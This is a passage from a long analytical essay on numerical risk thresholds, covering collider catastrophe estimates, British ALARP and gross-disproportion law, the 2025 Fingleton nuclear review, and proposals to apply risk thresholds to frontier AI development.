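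Littlewood and Strigini denied in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011) that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment could be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor, was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times less often than Sizewell B's.

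### The fear of strangelets

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory sends gold nuclei around a 2.4-mile ring in opposite directions and smashes them together. In 1999, shortly before it opened, some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a tiny clump of hypothetical matter containing strange quarks as well as the usual up and down quarks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them, growing until it consumed the planet.

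*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risk, traces part of the alarm to the physicist Frank Wilczek, who called a strangelet disaster "not plausible" in a letter to *Scientific American*. Questions about the collider's safety then multiplied in the press. Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss, for a report. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physics "firmly excluded" a catastrophe and that there was no reason to delay.

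They also offered a numerical check that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, causing collisions like those in the collider. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets at any appreciable rate, the Moon would no longer exist. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz made a similar argument about stars in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). If cosmic rays colliding in space made dangerous strangelets, the strangelets would eventually end up in new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do.

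Both groups applied the logic of failure-free testing, treating natural cosmic-ray collisions as the trials, so they had to ask whether those collisions were enough like the ones in a collider. When a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon, any strangelet it makes moves fast and might break up before it does harm. In a collider the nuclei meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to survive. Dar and colleagues addressed this by considering collisions in space whose products would slow down before reaching a star. Busza and colleagues gave three answers, each for a different level of pessimism about how strangelets form.

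In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) collected risk estimates for the collider's planned ten-year life. Dar and colleagues put the chance of a rapid catastrophe below 2 in 100 million, and the chance of a slow one, over a billion years, below 2 in a million. The revised figures from Busza and colleagues ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000.

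As Kent stressed, these are upper bounds, all compatible with a true risk of zero. They are also less firm than they look. Busza and colleagues' bounds correspond to a strangelet risk at which the Moon would have encountered an average of one dangerous strangelet so far, and it would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. For the 95% confidence that a software tester might ask for, the average would have to be about three, which would triple each bound.

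Some of the comments on the bounds were plainly wrong. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But their limit was 2 in a billion a year, which adds up to 1 over 500 million years and would permit the near-certain destruction of the Earth. In their first version, Busza and colleagues described some of their results as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", though one of those results allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the planet. They removed the phrase after Kent criticised it, and said that they were not trying to decide what limit was acceptable.

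### From probabilities to expected deaths

Kent's main objection was that the physicists had called the probabilities small without considering what was at stake. With 6 billion people alive, the main bound from Dar and colleagues allowed

$$2 \times 10^{-8} \times 6 \times 10^9 = 120$$

expected deaths, and the most cautious bound from Busza and colleagues allowed 60,000. Kent argued that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. Society usually regards a gamble on a huge loss as at least as bad as a certain loss of the average amount, which is why people buy insurance. So if 120 certain deaths were unacceptable, the gamble was too. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, according to *New Scientist*, but the multiplication is the standard first step in comparing risks of different sizes.

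For a threshold, Kent turned to British policy on burying radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk to the people most exposed until it was below 1 in 1,000,000 a year. He took a typical accident to kill about five people. If a larger accident must be rarer in proportion, the limit for killing everyone is

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 5}{6 \times 10^9} \approx 10^{-15}$$

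a year, or one in a million billion. Kent thought that an acceptable risk should be well below even that. Counting future generations would tighten the limit again. If 10 billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, with lives of 100 years each, extinction would prevent $10^{17}$ lives, and the limit would fall to about $10^{-22}$.

Kent's comparison is weak where it moves from individuals to the whole population. The Board's figure limits each individual's risk. Read literally, it would allow a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of killing everyone, because each person's risk would be 1 in 1,000,000, a level HSE would normally call broadly acceptable. With 6 billion people, that means 6,000 expected deaths a year. Kent had to add a rule of his own to cover the whole population, but a policy without any such rule would be much harder to defend.

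HSE's criterion for large accidents does address the number of deaths. Extending its line from 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year to today's 8 billion people gives, at a slope of 1,

$$F = \frac{0.01}{8 \times 10^9} = 1.25 \times 10^{-12}$$

a year, or about one in 800 billion. With a slope of 2 through the same starting point, the constant becomes $50^2/5{,}000 = 0.5$, and

$$F = \frac{0.5}{(8 \times 10^9)^2} \approx 8 \times 10^{-21}.$$

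HSE drew the line only for chemical sites and never made this extension. The calculation shows only what the line would imply if someone took it literally.

| Source of the figure | Yearly chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious bound | $10^{-6}$ |
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious bound | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ |
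| British line extended, slope 1 | $1.25 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Kent, from radiation policy | $10^{-15}$ |
| British line extended, slope 2 | $8 \times 10^{-21}$ |
| Kent, including future lives | $10^{-22}$ |

All the collider bounds are above the extended line, and the main one, from Dar and colleagues, exceeds it by a factor of 1,600. The choice of slope changes the limit by a factor of 160 million for the whole planet, but only tenfold for a chemical works that might kill 500 people, where a regulator can tolerate some disagreement about the slope. Research for HSE found little public support for the steeper slope.

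Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed a much looser standard, under which a man-made risk might be acceptable if it were smaller than $10^{-9}$. They based this on the probability that an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity hits the Earth, which is around $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-9}$ a year. Kent did not see why a natural danger should excuse one that people can easily avoid. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

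The American atomic bomb project offered an earlier precedent for choosing a number. Before the first bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance had been above 3 in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the Los Alamos analysis that could have produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought the figure was far too large and that Compton had invented it "off the top of his head".

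### When the safety argument may be wrong

Every figure for the colliders assumed that the argument behind it was correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what happens when that assumption might fail. Let $r$ be the chance of catastrophe that a safety report gives, which assumes that its argument is sound. Let $q$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, and $s$ the chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance of catastrophe is then

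$$(1-q)\,r + q\,s.$$

Suppose $r$ is one in a billion and $q$ and $s$ are each one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than extraordinary bad luck.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. One statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues also looked at hospital drug charts, where people get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time despite having every reason to be careful. The paper by Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps to reach its conclusion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at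 least one error in the argument would be about 0.3%, which is far greater than the risk the paper reported.

A calculation can also be wrong because its model leaves something out, even if the arithmetic is correct. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats its interior. Conservative inputs would not have fixed either calculation, because neither model included the missing factor.

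The case for RHIC had a gap of this sort. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because any observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if such disasters were common. They corrected for the effect and put the risk from accelerators below $10^{-12}$ a year, just under the extended British line. The experts who wrote and used the original assessments had missed the flaw, although correcting it did not reveal a higher risk. The correction itself depends on a model of how planets form.

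The weakest part of the method is $s$, the chance of disaster if the argument fails. A mistake in a proof that strangelets are harmless does not make them dangerous, and Ord and colleagues admitted that nobody has much idea what value to use. Someone who finds the scenario far-fetched can choose a tiny value and get back to a tiny risk, but then has to defend that choice. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, $s$ must be below 1 in 80 million to meet the extended British line, which is a confident claim about what happens when the experts are wrong.

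Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than holding on to it. They also considered that their own paper might be wrong, and found that even with a 90% chance of this, the one-in-a-billion risk in their example would still rise to about one in 10 million.

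*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, would cause a disaster. The figure reflects Mangano's confidence in the physics, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake, so it can't be used to compare the collider with a limit of $10^{-12}$ or $10^{-15}$.

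### Whether the colliders were justified

Both machines went ahead. The main justification at Brookhaven was theoretical. A disaster required stable strange matter, negatively charged strangelets and a collider able to make them, and Kent accepted that physicists generally found the arguments against all three convincing. He did not dispute that these arguments might be enough alone, but he objected that the laboratory had reassured the public with numerical bounds too weak to justify the reassurance. He understood that the US government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the first version of the report, and as far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh approval after the revision. In April 2003 its website still linked to the original.

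The safety argument for the LHC was better. Steven Giddings and Mangano published a study in 2008 with three layers, each needed only if the one before it failed. Several physical theories predict that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, so the Earth would also have trapped the ones that cosmic rays make, and it has survived. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than it has left, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

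Adding independent layers of argument reduces the chance that the whole argument is wrong much faster than rechecking one layer. Three arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed would have a 1 in a billion chance of all being flawed, if their flaws were unrelated. But these arguments share a good deal of physics, just as separately written programs share difficult inputs, so the true figure must be higher. Ord and colleagues praised the study but did not think it settled the question. Even if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought that figure needed its own argument.

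The years of safe running since then add little evidence of safety. By the testing rule, ten clean years support only the claim that the yearly risk is below about 30%, and survivors would see a clean record whatever the risk had been. The case for the colliders' safety still depends on the physics, which was and is strong. It was reasonable to believe that they were safe, but not to present the numerical bounds as sufficient proof or to let physicists decide, without a threshold agreed in advance, what risk the rest of the world should bear.

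Kent also thought that more theoretical work could almost certainly have improved the bounds, as perhaps could a cautious programme of smaller experiments first. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he wanted a second group of experts whose job was to find flaws in the safety case. These measures would have cost some money and caused some delay. An HSE inspector would have asked why Brookhaven had not taken them. To meet the British test, the laboratory would have had to show that the expense and delay were grossly disproportionate, not only that the risk was already very small.

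## The dispute over gross disproportion, 2007 to 2026

The words "gross disproportion" come from the *Edwards* judgment and do not appear in the 1974 Act. The European Commission thought the British test excused too many employers, while a review for the British government concluded in 2025 that it made nuclear operators spend too much.

### The European Commission's case

A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". Britain and Ireland had asked for the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" during the drafting, but the working party refused. Britain kept the words in its own law, and in March 2005 the European Commission took Britain to court.

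In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), a European Court of Justice case, the Commission argued that employers should be liable for any harm at work unless it came from something like an unforeseeable event beyond their control. British employers could avoid liability by proving that the cost of a precaution was grossly disproportionate to the risk, although the directive's preamble said that safety should not be subordinated to "purely economic considerations". ETUI-REHS, a European trade union research institute, objected more bluntly on moral grounds that the British test puts a price on human life, above which it is no longer worth protecting.

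Britain replied that its test was strict and that the courts ignored an employer's financial position. It also said that its number of workplace accidents had long been among the lowest in Europe.

The court dismissed the case on 14 June 2007. It held that the directive did not require countries to hold employers liable when they were not at fault. The Commission had also conceded that employers need not provide a risk-free workplace, and that some risks are too small to need precautions. After those concessions, the Commission could not explain what protection the British wording removed.

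The judges therefore found only that the Commission had not proved its case, and did not go so far as to approve the British test. In *Being reasonable*, McDonald warned at the time that the dispute might continue, because the court's Advocate General had supported dismissing the case but had written an opinion that could lead to a tougher test.

### An "unjustified gloss"

The next challenge came from a British judge, in a case brought by Mrs Baker. She had worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory since 1971, in noise of about 86 decibels, and had lost some of her hearing. A 1972 government code set a limit of 90 decibels but warned that this limit would not protect everyone. She sued under the Factories Act 1961, which required workplaces to be safe "so far as is reasonably practicable".

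The Court of Appeal found for her. Lady Justice Smith said an employer could refuse a precaution only if there was "at least a substantial disproportion" between its cost and the risk. The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), and Lord Mance called Smith's requirement "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the Act.

| Judge | Found for | View of the disproportion test |
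|---|---|---|
| Lord Mance | Employers | Called it an unjustified gloss |
| Lord Dyson | Employers | Adopted the two paragraphs before that remark, but did not mention the remark |
| Lord Saville | Employers | Agreed with Mance and Dyson, without discussing the test |
| Lord Kerr | Mrs Baker | Employer must prove gross disproportion |
| Lord Clarke | Mrs Baker | Relied on Kerr's reasoning |

The remark has limited authority. Mance had already decided that the factory was safe by the standards of its time, so he acknowledged that the question of what was reasonably practicable did "not strictly arise". Lawyers call such a comment obiter, which means later courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. The case also concerned an older statute, though one with the same key phrase. Only one of the five judges plainly rejected the test, while two plainly relied on it.

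Mance had some support in earlier law. In the UK Supreme Court he cited *Marshall v Gotham*, a 1954 House of Lords case about a miner killed by a hidden defect much like the one at Marine Colliery. In that case Lord Reid said that a practicable precaution must be taken unless "in the whole circumstances that would be unreasonable". He did not mention gross disproportion. The majority in *Baker* also thought that the duty was no stricter than the ordinary law of negligence. As Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* explains, the only differences they saw were that the employer has to prove the defence and that a breach can be a crime. Regulators can still use the gross disproportion test, but its legal basis is less secure than their guidance suggests.

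Mrs Baker would probably have lost whichever test the majority had chosen. The trial judge found no evidence that cost justified withholding ear protectors, so even a plain comparison of cost and risk might have required them. The employers won because the majority let them rely on the official limit of 90 decibels. Kerr objected that the code had told employers that some workers would be harmed below that level, and that the law should not deny protection to a minority "simply because they are a minority". An official figure for acceptable risk can therefore matter more than the comparison of cost and risk, because it may determine whether anyone makes that comparison.

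### Fingleton's evidence of over-design

In 2025 the Prime Minister asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) reported that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. He praised the industry's safety record but argued that ALARP had turned into a "ratchet" that required ever lower risks even when the benefit was negligible.

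Two of his examples come from the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design that Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. Its pool for spent fuel was high in the building, as is normal for reactors of this type. Some inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which grew out of HSE's nuclear inspectorate, objected because operators at Sizewell B may lift fuel only 30 centimetres. They treated this limit as relevant good practice, although the two designs are fundamentally different. One alternative was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long, which would have meant redesigning the whole site. Some alternatives would have increased the risk. The inspectors accepted the original design after a long and expensive argument.

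The other example is a set of high-efficiency air filters that the designers added to the ventilation. According to Fingleton, the benefit was one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. He doesn't give the cost of the filters, but it is possible to estimate what they were worth. If he means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the filters saved each person at most 0.0001 millisieverts, a yearly risk of 1 in 200 million. Suppose that 10,000 people each avoided that dose. At HSE's current value for a fatal injury, doubled for cancer, the benefit is

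$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{200{,}000{,}000} \times £2{,}264{,}000 \times 2 \approx £230 \text{ a year}.$$

Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the law would have required the company to spend only about £2,300 a year.

This calculation supports Fingleton's complaint about waste, but he may have partly misidentified the cause. The existing gross disproportion test would have rejected the filters. It would also have rejected the alternatives to the fuel pool, which Fingleton himself calls grossly disproportionate. And one of his success stories happened under the present law. The Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months on a new facility by arguing for proportionate protection against earthquakes.

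His account of how people behave is a better explanation. Operators rarely challenge an inspector, because they expect the argument to cost more than the extra equipment and fear for their reputation. Many face little competition, so they have little reason to save money. Most of their ALARP assessments are qualitative and include little analysis of costs. One operator told the taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it, but the regulator said that nobody had asked.

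Outsiders cannot easily check these examples because the review does not cite the evidence for its case studies, partly to let people speak openly. The review's largest cost figure for a single project is £700 million for protecting fish at Hinkley Point C, but that money was spent under the planning consent, not because of ALARP. Fingleton uses the figure to criticise habitats law.

### The dispute over 0.02 millisieverts

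Fingleton's other target is a number. ONR gives its inspectors two figures for each kind of risk: a "Basic Safety Level", which a new plant should at least meet, and a much lower "Basic Safety Objective", below which inspectors stop pressing for improvements. For the dose that a member of the public receives from normal operation, the objective is 0.02 millisieverts a year. It is HSE's threshold for broadly acceptable risk divided by the assumed cancer risk per millisievert:

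$$\frac{1/1{,}000{,}000}{5/100{,}000} = 0.02.$$

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts of radiation a year, mostly from natural sources and medicine, which is 135 times the objective. Someone in Cornwall, where the ground gives off more radon gas, receives 8.3 millisieverts a year. A transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. Fingleton concludes that the objective is far below what people consider broadly acceptable.

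The comparison with natural radiation is weaker than it looks. On the same assumption, the natural dose of 2.7 millisieverts a year carries a risk of about 1 in 7,400, but people would not let a factory impose a risk on its neighbours just because the natural risk is larger. The comparisons with the flight and Cornwall are better evidence, since people fly and move house without worrying about the dose, although they choose to do these things and get the benefit.

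Defenders of the objective point out that inspectors use it only to decide when to stop. Fingleton answers that ONR also describes these figures as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", so operators design to meet them. The regulator lowered several dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the danger had hardly changed. This is the review's clearest example of a ratchet, in which good performance by the industry led to a stricter benchmark for everyone.

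### A plain test of proportion

Fingleton recommended new regulations under the 1974 Act to replace the gross disproportion test with one of what is "proportionate". A court would consider the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, how many people it could harm and how badly, and the cost, time and difficulty of the precaution. It would also consider official policy guidance and whether the precaution might prevent a "desirable activity".

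Including that last consideration would be a large change. HSE weighed the cost of each safety measure but left the benefits of nuclear power to Parliament. Under Fingleton's test, an operator could argue that a precaution was disproportionate because it would stop the country from getting a power station.

He also wanted ministers rather than regulators to define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry, taking account of the country's need for energy and defence. He estimated that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, a benefit that inspectors cannot consider in individual decisions. Ministers would then direct regulators to treat any broadly acceptable risk as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to. At present, an operator whose risk is broadly acceptable must still take any further reasonably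 practicable precaution, even if no inspector asks for it.

An invented case shows what the change of test could do. Suppose that a serious failure at an old nuclear waste store would kill 100 people, and that its chance is 1 in 10,000 a year. This is exactly on the line that HSE drew for large accidents at chemical sites. A new cooling system would remove the risk for the store's remaining 40 years. Leaving out injuries, other damage and discounting, its benefit is

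$$100 \times £2{,}264{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 40 \approx £906{,}000.$$

The system costs £3 million.

| Test | Most the operator must spend | Must it buy the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain proportion, with cost and benefit weighed equally | £0.9 million | No |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 3 | £2.7 million | No |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 10 | £9.1 million | Yes |

Fingleton reports that in practice the factor is 10 at the Basic Safety Level and 1 at the Basic Safety Objective. Because this risk is at the upper limit, the operator would have to buy the system today but could refuse it under a plain test. For a risk near the bottom of the tolerable band, the two tests would give the same result. The reform would therefore make the most difference where the risk to people is highest, whereas Fingleton's example of the filters involves a low risk.

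The multiplier also protects people against bad estimates. If the true chance of failure were 1 in 2,500, the benefit would be £3.6 million and even the plain test would require the operator to buy the system. An operator who applied that test to the original estimate would wrongly reject the system. With a factor of 10, the operator buys it under either estimate. But if the original estimate was correct, the extra £2.1 million might have saved more lives elsewhere.

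A court might not apply Fingleton's test this mechanically. His list includes the number of people at risk, so a judge could decide that the chance of 100 deaths justified spending more than £906,000. But the list doesn't weight its factors, so two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same store. The disproportion factor is uncertain under the present test, but the test clearly favours the safety measure in a close case.

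### What the government has done

The Chancellor accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations at the Budget in November 2025. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published on 13 March 2026, sets out the detailed plan, which is more cautious than the review on some points.

| Subject | Fingleton's recommendation | Plan of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk | Ministers define it and direct regulators to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP | An expert panel clarifies the terms for the nuclear industry by June 2026, and ministers act further if that is not enough |
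| Gross disproportion | Replace it with a test of what is proportionate | Define it in legislation, after consulting by summer 2026 |
| Regulators' numerical targets | Review them at once and align them with international levels | Regulators publish revised guidance in December 2026 |

The government could define gross disproportion without abolishing it. The definition could set the factor at 10, at 2, or close to 1, and the government has promised that its choice will maintain the protection of workers and the public. A much lower factor seems unlikely to maintain that protection for risks near the upper limit, unless operators currently ignore the higher factor.

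The plan would also let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth in its work, which would make its role less distinct from Parliament's. The Prime Minister writes in the foreword that no one in the system should proceed with a decision that adds cost and delay "with little meaningful benefit". Few would dispute that principle, but people disagree about how large a benefit must be to count as meaningful.

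The new risk definitions have been delayed beyond June. ONR's revised safety assessment principles are due in December 2026, and HSE is reviewing its own ALARP guidance, which affects far more employers than the nuclear rules do.

The panel has a difficult task because the government has ruled out changing the legal dose limits, the tolerability framework, or the assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose. The figure of 0.02 millisieverts follows from the last two. International radiation experts recommend that the public receive no more than 0.3 millisieverts from a single source. If the panel adopted that figure instead, the risk under the same assumption would be about 1 in 67,000 a year, which is 15 times the usual threshold for broadly acceptable risk. The panel could reasonably say that inspectors should treat the 0.02 figure less rigidly, but it cannot raise it to 0.3 without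 accepting a higher risk.

Opponents of the reforms include the campaign group Stop Sizewell C and, in October 2026, the researchers Stirling and Johnstone. There is a good case for a narrower reform than Fingleton proposed. Requiring operators to estimate costs, and inspectors to explain why a precaution is worth having, would deal with the ramp and the filters without reducing what operators owe people who live with a high risk.

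### The American proposal

The international rule for radiation is that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account. ONR considers this broadly equivalent to ALARP, although Fingleton notes that other countries do not use gross disproportion. An American executive order signalled a move away from both ALARA and the assumption that every dose carries some risk, and a later US proposal, of July 2026, would abolish ALARA.

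Abolishing ALARA goes much further than anything planned in Britain. Fingleton wants to change how much weight safety gets against cost, but operators would still have to compare the two. If a country put nothing in ALARA's place, only the legal limit would protect a plant's neighbours. Under a public limit of 1 millisievert a year, like Britain's, their yearly risk could be as high as 1 in 20,000, on the usual assumption about radiation risk.

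The proposal is easier to defend if that assumption is wrong. Some critics think radiation does no harm below a certain threshold, and if the legal limit is under that threshold, further reductions waste money. The evidence at very low doses is too uncertain to settle this. International radiation experts acknowledge the uncertainty but still support the assumption as the best available basis for policy. The British government has also kept it, so it cannot use the critics' argument to justify relaxing its own rules.

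## Proposals to apply the framework to frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. HSE also calls its top band of risk "intolerable". But each company could choose where to set its thresholds, and could define them by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use the model.

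In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) asked how a developer should decide whether to start a large training run or release a model, and looked at how older industries make this kind of choice. Doing either means accepting some risk, but Koessler and her co-authors found no company with a clear limit on how likely and how severe a harm it would accept. They considered several designs, including the British arrangement of two limits with ALARP between them.

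### Computation, ability or risk

A limit on computation, the number of operations a developer uses to train a model, is the easiest to apply. The developer knows this number before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger because it predicts the model's capabilities, which only partly determine how much harm will follow.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards before developing a model further. One example is the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Developers can test for abilities, so by 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all built their safety policies around these thresholds.

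A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. For example, it could cap how many percentage points a model adds to the chance that cybercriminals do a certain amount of economic damage. HSE sets limits of this kind. Of the three types of threshold, this is the only one that accounts for how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, but it is also the hardest to check. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise regulators to use computation as a first filter, and companies to base most decisions on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them.

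Governments have mostly set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$. The EU act also says that the residual risk of "high-risk" AI systems must be "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable.

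### Two limits with ALARP between them

With a single risk threshold, a developer whose estimate is too high adds safeguards and estimates again, and may proceed once the estimate falls below the threshold. A second, lower threshold creates a middle band in which the developer may proceed only on some condition. In nuclear power, aerospace and shipping, that condition is often ALARP. Koessler and colleagues present this as an option for AI without recommending it, and note that the middle band could carry other conditions. A company might have to gather more information about the risk, or notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the decision. Feakins and colleagues argue for ALARP.

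The choice of condition matters most for a developer just below the upper limit. Suppose that better screening of biology questions would halve the risk from a new model and add 1% to the cost of running it. Under a single threshold, the developer could leave the screening out because the model already passes, but ALARP would require it unless the developer could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The same test would apply if cheaper or better screening became available the next year.

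Koessler and her co-authors also report the standard complaints that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation. Fingleton's review of nuclear regulation makes much the same case. His examples of the filters and the fuel-pool ramp show what could happen if AI inspectors asked for every conceivable safeguard and developers found it easier to give in. AI developers face different pressures, however. Fingleton blamed part of the waste on operators having little competition and so little reason to save money, whereas AI companies compete hard and lose ground with every delay.

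### From a limit on risk to a limit on ability

A developer needs a risk model to turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold. The model traces how a capability could lead to harm, and the developer uses it to find the level of capability at which the risk would cross the risk threshold without more safeguards. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to decide what equipment all plants must have.

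An invented example shows the steps. Suppose a regulator lets a single model add at most 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people, which is the frequency that HSE's line for chemical sites allows. Suppose also that 20 groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack, and that access to it raises each group's chance of success by $u$. The limit then requires

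$$20u \le \frac{1}{100{,}000}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u \le \frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000}.$$

If the developer's filters and identity checks stop 99 of every 100 groups, the model may help the others a hundred times as much, and the limit on $u$ rises to 1 in 20,000. The developer still has to work out which test result corresponds to that limit, perhaps by measuring how much better novices perform a laboratory task with the model's help. That result becomes the capability threshold, and reaching it triggers the requirement for the 99% safeguards.

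The calculation makes its assumptions visible, so an outsider can ask why the developer expects 20 groups and not 200, which would make the limit ten times stricter. Koessler and her co-authors point out that ignoring the likelihood of harm can make a threshold too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse a model cannot get access to it. When they wrote, companies seemed mostly to ask whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, without asking how likely the harm was.

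Koessler and colleagues would also let companies compare risk estimates directly with a threshold when they decide on a release. In both uses, they want the threshold to inform the decision without determining it, because the estimates are still so unreliable. If an estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to tell its board or commission more tests, but it would not automatically have to stop.

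Koessler and her co-authors would allow a company to keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if it has good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability brings substantial benefits. This is a sensible response to bad data, but it gives up much of the purpose of the British upper limit, because a company that may set a limit aside when its product is valuable is not really bound by it. Under the British scheme, the benefits lost by adding a safeguard count only below the limit, as part of the safeguard's cost. A nuclear operator whose workers exceeded HSE's radiation limit could not defend this by arguing that the electricity was useful.

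### The case for a stated limit

The best argument for risk thresholds is that they make a company name an acceptable level of risk before it sees the estimate, so it cannot move the level afterwards. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. Asquith made a similar point about timing in 1949, when he said that a mine owner must weigh cost against risk before an accident happens.

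A common unit also helps a developer spend its safety budget consistently. Without one, a company might unknowingly set its threshold for cyberattacks where the expected harm is ten deaths a year and its threshold for biological weapons where it is a thousand. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would reveal this, but think a threshold makes it more likely that somebody acts on them. A limit on risk also lets developers choose their safeguards, so the rule does not go out of date when a better method appears. The Robens Committee had preferred general duties to detailed rules partly for that kind of flexibility.

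However, Koessler and her co-authors caution that the risk is difficult to estimate at all. There are few past incidents to learn from, and nobody fully understands why the systems fail. The knowledge that does exist is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might attempt an attack.

A threshold also gives a company an incentive to produce a low estimate. One proposed remedy is to split the estimate between assessors so that no single assessor could control the total. For a biological attack, separate people would judge how much a model helps with the idea, with acquiring the agent, and with magnifying, formulating and releasing it. But if the company multiplies the five estimates and each is too low by a factor of two, the result is too low by a factor of $2^5 = 32$. Assessors who rely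 on the same information from the same company may well err in the same direction, much as separate programming teams made mistakes on the same inputs.

Another objection is that a general-purpose model resembles electricity, whose suppliers are not responsible for everything people do with it. Koessler and her co-authors accept that a regulator would have to specify which harms count. They think a limit on developers is most justified where a single event could do great damage and no other company stands between the model and the harm.

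The remaining objection is that setting a limit requires agreement on the value of a life, the claims of future generations and the right amount of caution. This is true, but a company that releases a model has already taken a position on all three, even if it has not written it down.

### What other industries' numbers offer

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have chosen acceptable levels of risk by looking at the risks people already tolerate, by copying other industries, or by comparing costs and benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries, which may be why many regulators use the same figure for individual risk, 1 in 1,000,000 a year.

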